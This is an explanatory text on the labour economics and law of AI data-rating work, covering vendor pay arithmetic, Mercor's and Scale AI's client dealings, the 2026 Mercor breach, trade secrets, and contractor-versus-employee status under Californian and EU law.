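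A client that pays for full-time staff bears the cost of quiet periods itself. One client in India paid for nearly 100 people to check the bills from shops without tills, around the clock. The annotators' shifts still varied with the client's demand. Every week the client changed how many people it wanted in the morning, afternoon and night, with more at night when North American shops were busy. Annotators got six days off a month, which might not be consecutive or fall at a weekend.

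### When new instructions take longer

The developer's changes between batches can also upset the vendor's budget. Let $N$ be the number of ratings, $p$ the price of each, $w$ the raters' hourly pay and $t$ the hours that each rating takes. The vendor's margin is

$$M = N(p - wt)$$

In the tenant order, the client pays the vendor $20 for each of 1,200 ratings. Each rating takes 20 minutes, and the vendor pays raters $40 an hour, so a rating costs it $13.33. If the client then asks raters to check every deadline against an official source and the time rises to 30 minutes, the vendor pays raters $20 per rating and has no margin left.

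| | Paid hours | Client pays | Hourly pay | Vendor keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 400 | $24,000 | $40 | $8,000 |
| New instructions, same price and pay | 600 | $24,000 | $40 | $0 |
| Vendor cuts pay | 600 | $24,000 | $26.67 | $8,000 |
| Vendor keeps the 20-minute limit | 400 | $24,000 | $40 | $8,000 |
| Client pays more | 600 | $32,000 | $40 | $8,000 |

Keeping the old 20-minute limit after adding new checks lowers raters' hourly pay, although it looks kinder than cutting the rate. A rater who does the checks properly needs 30 minutes, ten of them unpaid, so $40 an hour becomes $26.67. Raters who can't afford that will skip the checks. A flat fee of $13.33 per rating has the same effect without an announced pay cut.

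The client's bill is $24,000 in every row but the last, so the client may not realise that its new instruction has reduced raters' pay or that raters are ignoring the instruction. The client could ask the vendor to time the new task on 20 pairs and agree in advance to adjust the price. Buying by the hour would avoid this pressure on raters, but the client would pay $36,000 and the vendor would keep $12,000, so the vendor would profit from slow work. The client would then want proof of the hours, which is one reason for monitoring software.

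Dzieza's interviews suggest that raters often bear the cost. Katya's third project was almost the same as her first, but she also had to find prompts the model failed on, in the same time per task and for $8 an hour less. Nearly every worker Dzieza spoke to said pay had fallen as projects went on. These are workers' accounts, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, but the accounts are consistent with the arithmetic.

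### Mercor's project for Meta

The best-documented pay cut came in November 2025. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that Mercor ended Musen, a project for Meta that had employed more than 5,000 people at its peak. Some of them ranked the outputs of different models. In an email, Mercor attributed the decision to "project scope changes". It soon offered the workers a place on Nova, a similar project that paid $16 an hour instead of $21. A contractor who moved to Nova said the tasks were the same.

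According to Forbes, managers had told people in October to expect work until at least December, so the end surprised them. There had been some warning signs. VnExpress's *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, which relays Forbes's reporting, mentions recent pauses and cuts to promised hours.

Mercor told workers that Nova would have steadier work and a higher limit on hours, and that it had chosen the $16 rate to "offer greater earning stability". Wilkins, in *AI Companies Are Treating Their Workers Like Human Garbage*, interprets this as more work for less pay. The hourly rate was lower, but a worker's total income could still rise if Mercor provided the promised hours. Someone who had worked 30 hours a week at $21 would need just over 39 hours at $16 to earn the same $630.

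A Mercor spokesperson called Business Insider's information "inaccurate" without saying which part, and added that the company is open about the work being temporary. Meta declined to comment. Mercor didn't explain in its email whether Meta had also reduced what it paid. If 5,000 people worked 20 hours a week, a $5 cut in hourly pay would have added $500,000 a week to Mercor's margin if Meta's price stayed the same, and nothing if Meta had also lowered its price by $5 an hour.

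Many accepted the lower rate because they needed the income. The rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states, and Dzieza quotes a supervisor who wrote that Mercor wouldn't actively recruit in those states but would let people already on the project stay. Business Insider also heard from a worker whose earlier project had closed and reopened at $10 an hour less, so Musen may not have been unusual.

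### Codenames and unnamed clients

Forbes reported that Mercor never officially named the client on Musen, but that workers heard it was Meta and could see that the videos all came from Meta's apps. Raters on many projects have fewer clues. Managers refer to "the client", the project has a codename, and raters who work out who the client is are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. One Mercor agreement allowed workers to describe their job only in general phrases such as "providing expertise in XYZ domain". Some workers are so afraid of breaking these rules that they use a second codename in online forums, such as "Poe" for Raven.

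Clients have good commercial reasons for some of this secrecy. A competitor can learn from guidelines and rubrics what a developer wants its next model to do and how it plans to get there. After a security breach at Mercor, The Next Web (2026) pointed out that a rival can copy a dataset, but a training method is harder to reproduce and so more valuable to keep secret. According to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026), Meta paused its projects with Mercor, contractors lost the ability to log hours, and Mercor didn't tell them exactly why.

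Secrecy also makes labour cheaper. Matthew McMullen, who has worked in the data industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that raters who can't prove their experience can't ask for pay that reflects it. A lawyer who wrote 200 excellent rubrics for a leading developer can't show them to another vendor, so that vendor will probably treat the lawyer as a beginner.

Raters who don't know what a project is for could give the same reply opposite scores if they guess differently. Katya didn't know the purpose of her Sunday evening project, which involved grading the tone of chatbot conversations. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. If the chatbot was a language tutor, it should probably have corrected their mistakes, but in an ordinary assistant the same corrections might seem rude. In *I Work in Hollywood*, Fowler describes grading intimate conversations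 about people's feelings and families while wondering whether the users knew that they had shared them as training data.

A client can hide its name and still give raters the information they need. The tenant client could write: "Tenants in several countries use this chatbot. We will use your ratings to choose between two versions." A competitor would learn almost nothing from that, but a lawyer rating the answers would understand why it is dangerous to give a deadline that is correct in only one country.

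### When the client's categories prevail

Raters who know the purpose of a project may still have little say in how it classifies things. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at image-labelling companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia and did 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers. When they asked what "quality" meant, they repeatedly heard that it meant doing what the client expects.

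One client of the Sofia company wanted labels for faces in photographs from mobile phones. Annotators had to choose a sex, an age group and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. The list mixed nationalities with broader groups and had no separate option for people from the Middle East, although about 98% of the company's workers came from there. Yet the annotators told the researchers the task was easy. One insisted that anybody could see who was over 65 by zooming in on the face. The founder knew the project was sensitive, but said that when in doubt "we usually obey everything that they say".

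Even when a potential client left the categories open, the workers tried to guess what it wanted. The Buenos Aires team had to count and classify vehicles in footage of a petrol station, and they disagreed over whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. A quality analyst explained that the team imagined what the client would value most. A reviewer recalled being certain of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client rejected it, and she concluded that she had been wrong all along.

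Whether she was wrong depends on what the labels were for. Under Coyne's extension model, the client is entitled to decide whether an SUV counts as a car, because it knows what it wants to count. But approving a label doesn't make somebody 65, and telling lawyers to accept version A's deadline doesn't make the deadline correct. If the client is paying for knowledge it lacks, a rater's objection may be the most useful thing it gets.

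Several annotators interviewed by Miceli and colleagues found their work easier with clear instructions and fewer classes, and felt overwhelmed without them. The researchers don't argue that standard categories are harmful in themselves. The two companies hired people from poor or refugee backgrounds to label images, so the findings may not fully apply to well-paid lawyers who judge chatbots. Lawyers may be more willing to object, though perhaps not if objecting takes ten minutes of a 20-minute limit.

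Later fieldwork shows how such pressure can remove difficult cases from the data. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues observed annotators who had to decide whether pairs of products matched. One annotator couldn't tell whether an item was a film or a video game, and neither could her colleagues. A colleague advised her to skip it, because a wrong answer would lower their accuracy score and lead to a lecture from managers. The client would have received a cleaner batch without learning that its categories didn't fit the product.

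Scoring individual accuracy can also discourage people from helping each other. On the shop project, three or four annotators worked together on the bill of an adult with three children running around taking things off the shelves. Each annotator followed one child through the video. The records could credit only one person, so the others' time looked unproductive.

### Getting a rater's question to the client

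At the Buenos Aires company, a difficult question went from the annotator to the reviewer, then to the team leader, the quality department and finally the client. Anyone before the client could answer it by guessing what the client wanted, and the client would then never learn that its instructions were unclear. A few changes to the contract and the task screen could make that less likely.

The simplest way to let raters report unclear guidelines is a button marked "guidelines unclear", separate from the skip button. The rater picks the two readings that seem possible, and the item doesn't count towards their accuracy or speed until somebody has answered. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that an unsure rater's answer may not reflect any real preference, so a forced choice would hide the problem.

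The contract can name a person at the client who answers raters' questions within one working day, and provide paid time for asking them. If questions take up 5% of the tenant project's 400 hours, they cost $1,200 at the vendor's rate. Miceli and colleagues would also have the client record who chose the categories and who settled each doubtful case, so that later users know whose judgment the data reflects.

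Raters can't ask about a misunderstanding they haven't noticed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends interviews in which raters explain how they understand a criterion such as "helpful". One generalist might think a helpful response answers the tenant directly, while another might think it tells the tenant what to do next. Interviewing six raters for half an hour each would cost the client $180, less than 1% of the order, and could reveal the difference before anyone has rated a pair.

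There is some evidence that acting on what raters report improves consistency, since agreement rose in both Nakamura and colleagues' study and *Multimodal RewardBench* after the researchers clarified their instructions. These results concern the effect of clearer instructions, not how questions reached the client.

The tenant client can judge its own channel by having a sample of old items rated again after a rule change. If a lawyer's question led to the new rule and many of the old marks change, the question revealed a real fault in the guidelines. If none change, the lawyers had probably been reading the old rule as the client intended.

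## Who owns the vendors and the data, and who is the employer

When a lawyer on the tenant project asks about an unclear rule, the answer may come from the client, the vendor or an agency that works for the vendor. The lawyer's employer might be any of these three or none of them. One of the client's competitors might also own part of the vendor. These arrangements affect who can read the 400 questions and whether anyone pays the lawyer for time spent learning the guidelines.

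### Four ways to organise rating work

A client can employ raters itself or hire an outsourcing firm that employs them. It can also use an online platform, where raters are usually independent contractors, or an expert marketplace, which recruits contractors by profession.

| Form | Who trains the raters | Who keeps their knowledge | Who can see the client's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | The client | The client, while the staff stay | The client's own staff |
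| Outsourcing firm with employees | The firm, using the client's guidelines | The firm, while the staff stay | The firm's raters, leads and managers |
| Online platform with contractors | Mostly the raters themselves, using the platform's materials | Individual raters, who may leave after one project | Platform staff and a large, changing group of contractors |
| Expert marketplace | The experts arrive trained in their profession, and the marketplace or client teaches the task | The experts, who may work for a rival next | Marketplace staff and the experts, unless the client uses its own system |

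In-house work keeps the data inside the company, but the company needs enough people who are willing to do it. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes a 6,500-person unit into which Meta drafted engineers to label data. Staff call it "the gulag", and Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious". Engineers who resent the job may rate coding tasks carelessly even when they understand them perfectly.

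An outsourcing firm can build experience with one client over years, as the Indian annotation centres did. The client loses that experience if it switches vendors.

Online platforms can supply far more people. Scale AI's platform, Outlier, has more than 900,000 freelancers, according to Bot Mutiny. Teaching that many people a new set of guidelines is expensive, and raters bear much of the cost. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man in Brighton who earned $15 an hour for about 36 hours of tasks and nothing for 12 hours of training, or $11.25 an hour overall. Unpaid training can also be poor. In the Communications Workers of America survey, which wasn't limited to platforms, 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

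Expert marketplaces recruit people who already know the subject. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026), a Chinese profile of Mercor, describes an advert for a bilingual expert in Chinese law at $70 to $80 an hour. Applicants needed an advanced law degree and two years of practice in China, and had to pass two AI interviews and a paid trial. The project was due to last two months, after which the lawyer would know a good deal about what the client wanted from its model and could take a similar job for a competitor. A confidentiality agreement can stop the lawyer from sharing the client's guidelines, but the lawyer can still use the rubric-writing skills gained on the project.

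Most large developers mix these forms. According to 周, the developers' own researchers usually set the training goals, main tests and data standards, while vendors find experts, check their credentials and run production. Mercor also offers to recruit and manage people while the client controls the data and may use its own platform. Under that arrangement, the vendor on the tenant project could see the lawyers' hours but not the questions. The client would have to check the ratings itself because the vendor couldn't see the work.

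### When a competitor owns part of the vendor

The vendor sees the tenant client's questions, rubrics and error marks, from which a rival could learn which parts of housing law the client's chatbot gets wrong and what the client plans to fix. If that rival owned half the vendor, it might get this information through a shared director or an employee who changed jobs. The vendor might also keep its best lawyers for the rival's projects, which the client would find hard to detect. Even if the vendor did nothing wrong, its profits from the client would make the rival's investment more valuable.

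In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, whose clients included Meta's competitors. 新浪财经's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) describes the shares as non-voting, but Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang is both chairman of its board and Meta's chief AI officer. His two roles gave those competitors reason to worry about Meta seeing their data, even without evidence that it had.

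*Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) reports that several longtime clients, including direct competitors of Meta, paused their work with Scale after the deal. Press reports at the time said that Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to leave and that OpenAI was winding down its work. About a month after the deal, Scale cut roughly 14% of its workforce. Google and OpenAI may have kept some work with Scale or returned later, because both Faisal and Bot Mutiny list them among the companies Scale serves in late 2026. Neither source gives the size of their orders.

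Scale has since moved towards building AI systems for businesses and governments. Its clients include the Mayo Clinic and the US Department of Defense. In July 2026 it chose Francis deSouza, formerly of Google Cloud, as chief executive. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Scale's applications business was on course to overtake its data business within 18 months. Scale had about 1,300 full-time staff by the middle of the year. In early December it laid off dozens more from the team that serves AI developers, but said it would keep investing in that work.

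Meta's stake probably explains only part of this decline. Faisal also points out that the largest developers now do more of their data work in-house and want more specialised evaluation. But Mercor, which sells specialised work to many of the same developers, grew very quickly over the same period.

### Mercor's investors and its Chinese clients

Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of a year earlier. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) lists Nvidia, Salesforce and Zoom among the investors, alongside earlier backers such as Benchmark, Felicis and General Catalyst. Part of the money went to employees who sold shares. The rest will pay for research and for systems to train and test AI agents, as Mercor tries to win more business outside the AI labs.

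Nvidia is an investor in Mercor and, according to 周, an important client. It also develops its own models, so Mercor has a smaller version of Scale's conflict of interest. The size of Nvidia's stake isn't public, but $750 million is only 3.75% of $20 billion, and Nvidia bought only part of that. A stake that small gives Nvidia much less reason to favour or interfere with Mercor than Meta has with Scale. Other clients might still ask whether Nvidia gets a board seat or regular reports about the business.

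Mercor's plans in China have caused more argument. It plans to open an Asian office in 2027, from which it hopes to win more Chinese clients, according to The Information. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that Mercor's head has confirmed it already has Chinese clients but says they bring in less than 1% of revenue. At June's annual rate of $2 billion, that would be under $20 million a year.

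The whole market is larger. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) relays an estimate from Forbes that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Two entrepreneurs gave Forbes that figure and said that they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, so it is quite uncertain. The newsletter ChinaTalk named nine American vendors in connection with work for Chinese labs, and reported data indicating that Mercor had sold software-engineering training environments to Alibaba. (In such an environment, a model practises tasks in a simulated workplace and gets feedback.)

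Critics, including the founders of Scale and the rival vendor Micro1, object to Mercor selling training data to Chinese developers. Mercor's head denies helping them copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, Fenkell (2026) writes for Scale that the company has turned down revenue rather than sell to Chinese labs, and that two US House committees want Congress to examine such sales. Scale has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with Mercor and sells to the US military.

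If the vendor resold a dataset that OpenAI had ordered and owned, it would probably be breaking its contract. It may be free to sell a standard dataset that it made at its own expense, and Forbes describes vendors offering such datasets to several buyers. The vendor could also hire the same experts to write new tasks like those they had written for OpenAI. This would be harder to police because no file would change hands, but the Chinese client would still benefit from what the experts had learned.

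### The 2026 breach at Mercor

A vendor with many clients can also lose several companies' secrets at once. On 27 March 2026, hackers published two infected versions of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI models. The versions were online for only about 40 minutes, but Mercor was among thousands of companies affected. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives these figures, which come from court filings and the hackers' own claims:

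| Material | Amount |
|---|---|
| Video interviews and identity documents | About 3 terabytes |
| Source code of Mercor's platform | 939 gigabytes |
| User database | 211 gigabytes |

Data from the Mercor breach may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 contractors and customers, and may reveal how developers choose their training data and instruct raters. Mercor confirmed the breach and said outside investigators were examining it, but didn't answer specific questions about the hackers' claims (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Samples the hackers published seemed to include internal Slack messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

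Meta stopped its work with Mercor indefinitely after the breach, and according to 茄子 it still hadn't resumed by late July. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running, Anthropic made no public comment, and Google was reportedly assessing the damage. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, says the breach lost Mercor Meta's business, and lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. Mercor's revenue kept rising, so its other large clients evidently thought the risk was worth taking or had trouble finding a replacement.

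A client can limit the damage by dividing its work between vendors. If each vendor has a 2% chance of a breach in a given year, a client with one vendor has a 2% chance of exposing everything. With half the work at each of two vendors, it has about a 4% chance of exposing half and only a 0.04% chance of exposing everything, provided the breaches are independent. They may not be, since both vendors might use the same infected software library.

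Contractors have fewer ways to protect themselves after a leak than developers, who can rewrite their guidelines, because a rater can't easily change a face or a Social Security number. Bindley (2026) reports in *USA*, a Wall Street Journal extract, that workers filed at least seven class actions in the weeks after the breach. They accuse Mercor of sharing data from contractors' computers with clients and of using recorded job interviews to train AI models. Mercor disputes the claims and calls them speculative.

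### Trade secrets and the ownership of submitted work

In US law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep private. Guidelines and rubrics can easily qualify. The tenant rubric gives location a weight of 5 and a direct answer a weight of 2, from which a competitor could learn how the client resolves a conflict between caution and directness. A competitor would learn little from one rubric, but 400 of them, written for questions the current chatbot gets wrong, would provide a list of its weaknesses and a plan for fixing them.

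The requirement to take reasonable steps to keep information secret helps explain the codenames and confidentiality agreements. A client that let thousands of raters discuss its rubrics freely would have trouble persuading a court that the rubrics were secret.

In the United States, an employer normally owns the copyright in what its employees write at work, while an independent contractor usually keeps it unless a written agreement transfers it. A vendor that uses contractors therefore needs each of them to sign over their copyright, and its contract with the client has to pass those rights on. Otherwise the client might pay for 400 rubrics and get only permission to use them. Copyright covers the wording of a rubric but not the law behind it, so a lawyer who writes rubrics on deposit rules can still explain those rules to anyone.

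People can't sign over what they don't own. Suppose a housing lawyer pastes a checklist from her law firm into her work for a vendor. The firm may own the checklist, and if it does, her contract with the vendor doesn't give the chatbot company any right to it. If the checklist contains details of a case, she may also have broken her duty to the firm's client. One of the suits against Mercor makes a related claim, that the company trained clients' models on materials that other companies might own.

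This risk grows as developers ask for more realistic work. A banker who has to produce a convincing set of deal documents in a few hours will be tempted to adapt old ones. Having experts sign a promise that their work is original mostly settles who is to blame if it isn't. A vendor could ask them to declare where their material came from and pay them for enough time to write it from scratch.

### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

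Ownership is fairly simple when one company employs the raters, but Google's raters worked under several companies. Google hired GlobalLogic, which Hitachi owns, and GlobalLogic hired some raters directly and others through agencies. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025), which summarises a September 2025 WIRED account, reports that GlobalLogic eventually had as many as 2,000 "super raters" and used agencies because it couldn't recruit quickly enough.

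Its direct staff earned $28 to $32 an hour, while agency staff earned $18 to $22 for the same work, a gap of $20,000 over a 2,000-hour year. The gap probably has more to do with the agency taking a share of the price than with any difference in the work. One rater who had got a permanent job said nearly 80% of her colleagues were still on contracts without benefits or paid leave.

GlobalLogic dismissed more than 200 raters in August 2025. One of them, Andrew Lauzon, asked why and was told only of a "ramp-down on the project". Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using the raters' work to train an AI system to rate responses automatically. Replacement is therefore a plausible motive, but such a system could also be meant to help or check raters, and the documents don't establish why the raters were dismissed.

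The dispute had started by February 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported a labour complaint over GlobalLogic's new policy on "social spaces". A task lead named Levario said the company had introduced the policy after he circulated a union survey about pay and conditions. By September, at least two workers had complained of retaliation to the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that protects employees who organise. The board does not protect independent contractors, so freelancers on a platform such as Outlier would first have to show that they were employees.

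Google says that GlobalLogic and its agencies are the employers and "are responsible for the employment and working conditions" of the raters. It also says that it audits suppliers against a code of conduct. The Alphabet Workers Union wants Google to make sure that its vendors respect workers' rights.

US law can treat two companies as joint employers if both actually control matters such as pay, hours, discipline and dismissal. Google decided how raters should judge a response, including whether they could skip an unfamiliar subject. But a customer can specify what it is buying without employing the people who make it. The case for treating Google as a joint employer would be much stronger if it also set individual raters' pay or chose whom to dismiss. Google could reduce the pay gap without becoming the employer by requiring equal pay for equal work in its contract with GlobalLogic.

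### Contractor or employee in California

The lawsuits against Scale AI raise a more basic question, because Outlier's raters officially have no employer. AlgorithmWatch describes three cases in California:

- In October 2024, workers sued Scale, Outlier and the staffing firm HireArt over the dismissal of more than 500 people, allegedly without the 60 days' notice that the law requires.
- In December 2024, the former contractor Steve McKinney accused Scale of misclassifying workers and of paying only part of a promised $25 an hour.
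- In January 2025, a worker from San Diego claimed unpaid overtime and rest periods.

Workers have brought similar misclassification claims against Surge AI and Mercor. AlgorithmWatch describes the workers' claims against Scale but reports no rulings, so these remain allegations.

California assumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can prove three things:

1. The worker is free from the company's control over how they do the work, in practice as well as in the contract.
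2. The work falls outside the company's usual business.
3. The worker has an independent business of the same kind.

Vendors rely mainly on flexibility to argue that raters are not employees. Outlier's terms contain no "promise of work", and raters use their own equipment and choose when to log on. Scale calls this a low-commitment way to earn extra income, and some raters value the flexibility. But flexible hours help vendors meet only the first condition, and many employees have them too.

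The second condition looks hardest for a vendor to meet, because a company that sells ratings will struggle to argue that rating is outside its usual business. It could say that it only runs a marketplace connecting clients with experts. That argument is much weaker if the vendor sets the pay, assigns the tasks and checks the work than if clients choose the experts and experts set their own prices.

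A housing lawyer with her own practice may meet the third condition, while a student who rates chatbots for one platform probably doesn't. California also exempts lawyers, doctors and some other licensed professionals from this test in certain circumstances. For exempt workers, courts weigh a longer list of factors, the most important of which is control over the work. The exemption may not cover a lawyer who rates a chatbot, because it isn't obvious that she is practising law.

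The vendor's costs depend heavily on whether raters are contractors or employees. In the tenant order, the vendor pays raters $16,000 for 400 hours. Suppose it uses 40 contractors and each spends two unpaid hours learning the guidelines. If they were employees, the vendor would owe another $3,200 for those 80 hours and about $1,470 in payroll taxes. Its margin would fall from $8,000 to about $3,330, before any insurance or overtime.

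Companies in other industries have paid to end such disputes. Law360's *Lyft To Pay $272.5M To Settle California Misclassification Suit* reports a 2026 agreement that state officials called the largest of its kind in California's history. In October 2026, a staffing app went further and agreed to treat all its California workers as employees, according to Law360's *Staffing App Will Pay $2.3M, Treat Drivers As Employees*. Both cases concerned drivers, and a settlement doesn't bind a court deciding about raters, but the cases show that flexible hours don't guarantee that the company will win.

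### When quality control looks like employment

Many methods that make ratings more consistent also give the vendor more control over raters. A customer can tell an independent lawyer what a finished job must contain, but the more the vendor also dictates when, where and how she works, the more she looks like an employee.

| Aim on the tenant project | Mostly controls the result | Also controls how the lawyer works |
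|---|---|---|
| Accurate error marks | Reject marks that miss a serious legal error | Dictate which sources to check, and in what order |
| Delivery on time | Set a deadline for the batch | Require fixed shifts |
| Fair payment | Agree a price for each pair | Record the screen and deduct idle minutes |
| Consistent judgments | Supply guidelines and test items | Require weekly training and scripted explanations |

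No single item in the last column is decisive, and courts look at what happens in practice as well as at the contract. According to AlgorithmWatch, Outlier times tasks automatically, and on some projects raters earn less or nothing if a task exceeds its time limit. A rater can choose which evening to work but has little control once the timer starts.

Fairer supervision can also count as control. Mercor's public policy requires a person to review the screenshots and the circumstances before deducting hours. This protects raters from software errors, but it also means a manager is checking how they spend their time.

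A client that takes over from the vendor faces a similar problem. If it runs the tenant project on its own system and answers the lawyers' questions directly, it gets better data and keeps the vendor from seeing its own questions. But if it also sets the lawyers' hours and decides who stays, a court may consider it a joint employer. Vendors and clients therefore have a legal reason to avoid training and supervision that would improve the ratings. A client that needs close supervision could use employees and budget for their full cost.

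Workers who want to prove that a company controls their work need records of timers, scores and instructions, and the vendor holds most of these. The October 2026 complaints against Outlier in Europe also allege that it did not answer data requests, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). Scale has rejected the complaints.

### Raters in the European Union

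The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, makes such claims easier. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Each country's law and collective agreements define direction and control, so similar raters in Portugal and Germany could still differ in employment status.

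The directive covers work done in the EU, including work done entirely online, even if the platform is based in San Francisco. It applies to companies that organise individuals' paid work for customers and use automated systems to monitor them or make decisions about them. Outlier very probably fits that description, and an expert marketplace that uses AI interviews and tracks hours may too. An outsourcing firm whose managers assign and check work by hand probably doesn't, but its raters usually have employment contracts already. The directive doesn't cover the man in Brighton, because Britain has left the EU.

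Some of the directive's protections also apply to people who are genuinely self-employed. Platforms must tell workers about automated monitoring and decisions, and may not collect data while they aren't working. A person must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons. A rater in Lisbon whose project disappears could therefore demand an explanation without first proving that the vendor is her employer. Whether she can enforce that right yet depends on whether Portugal has put it into national law, because a directive generally doesn't bind private companies by itself.
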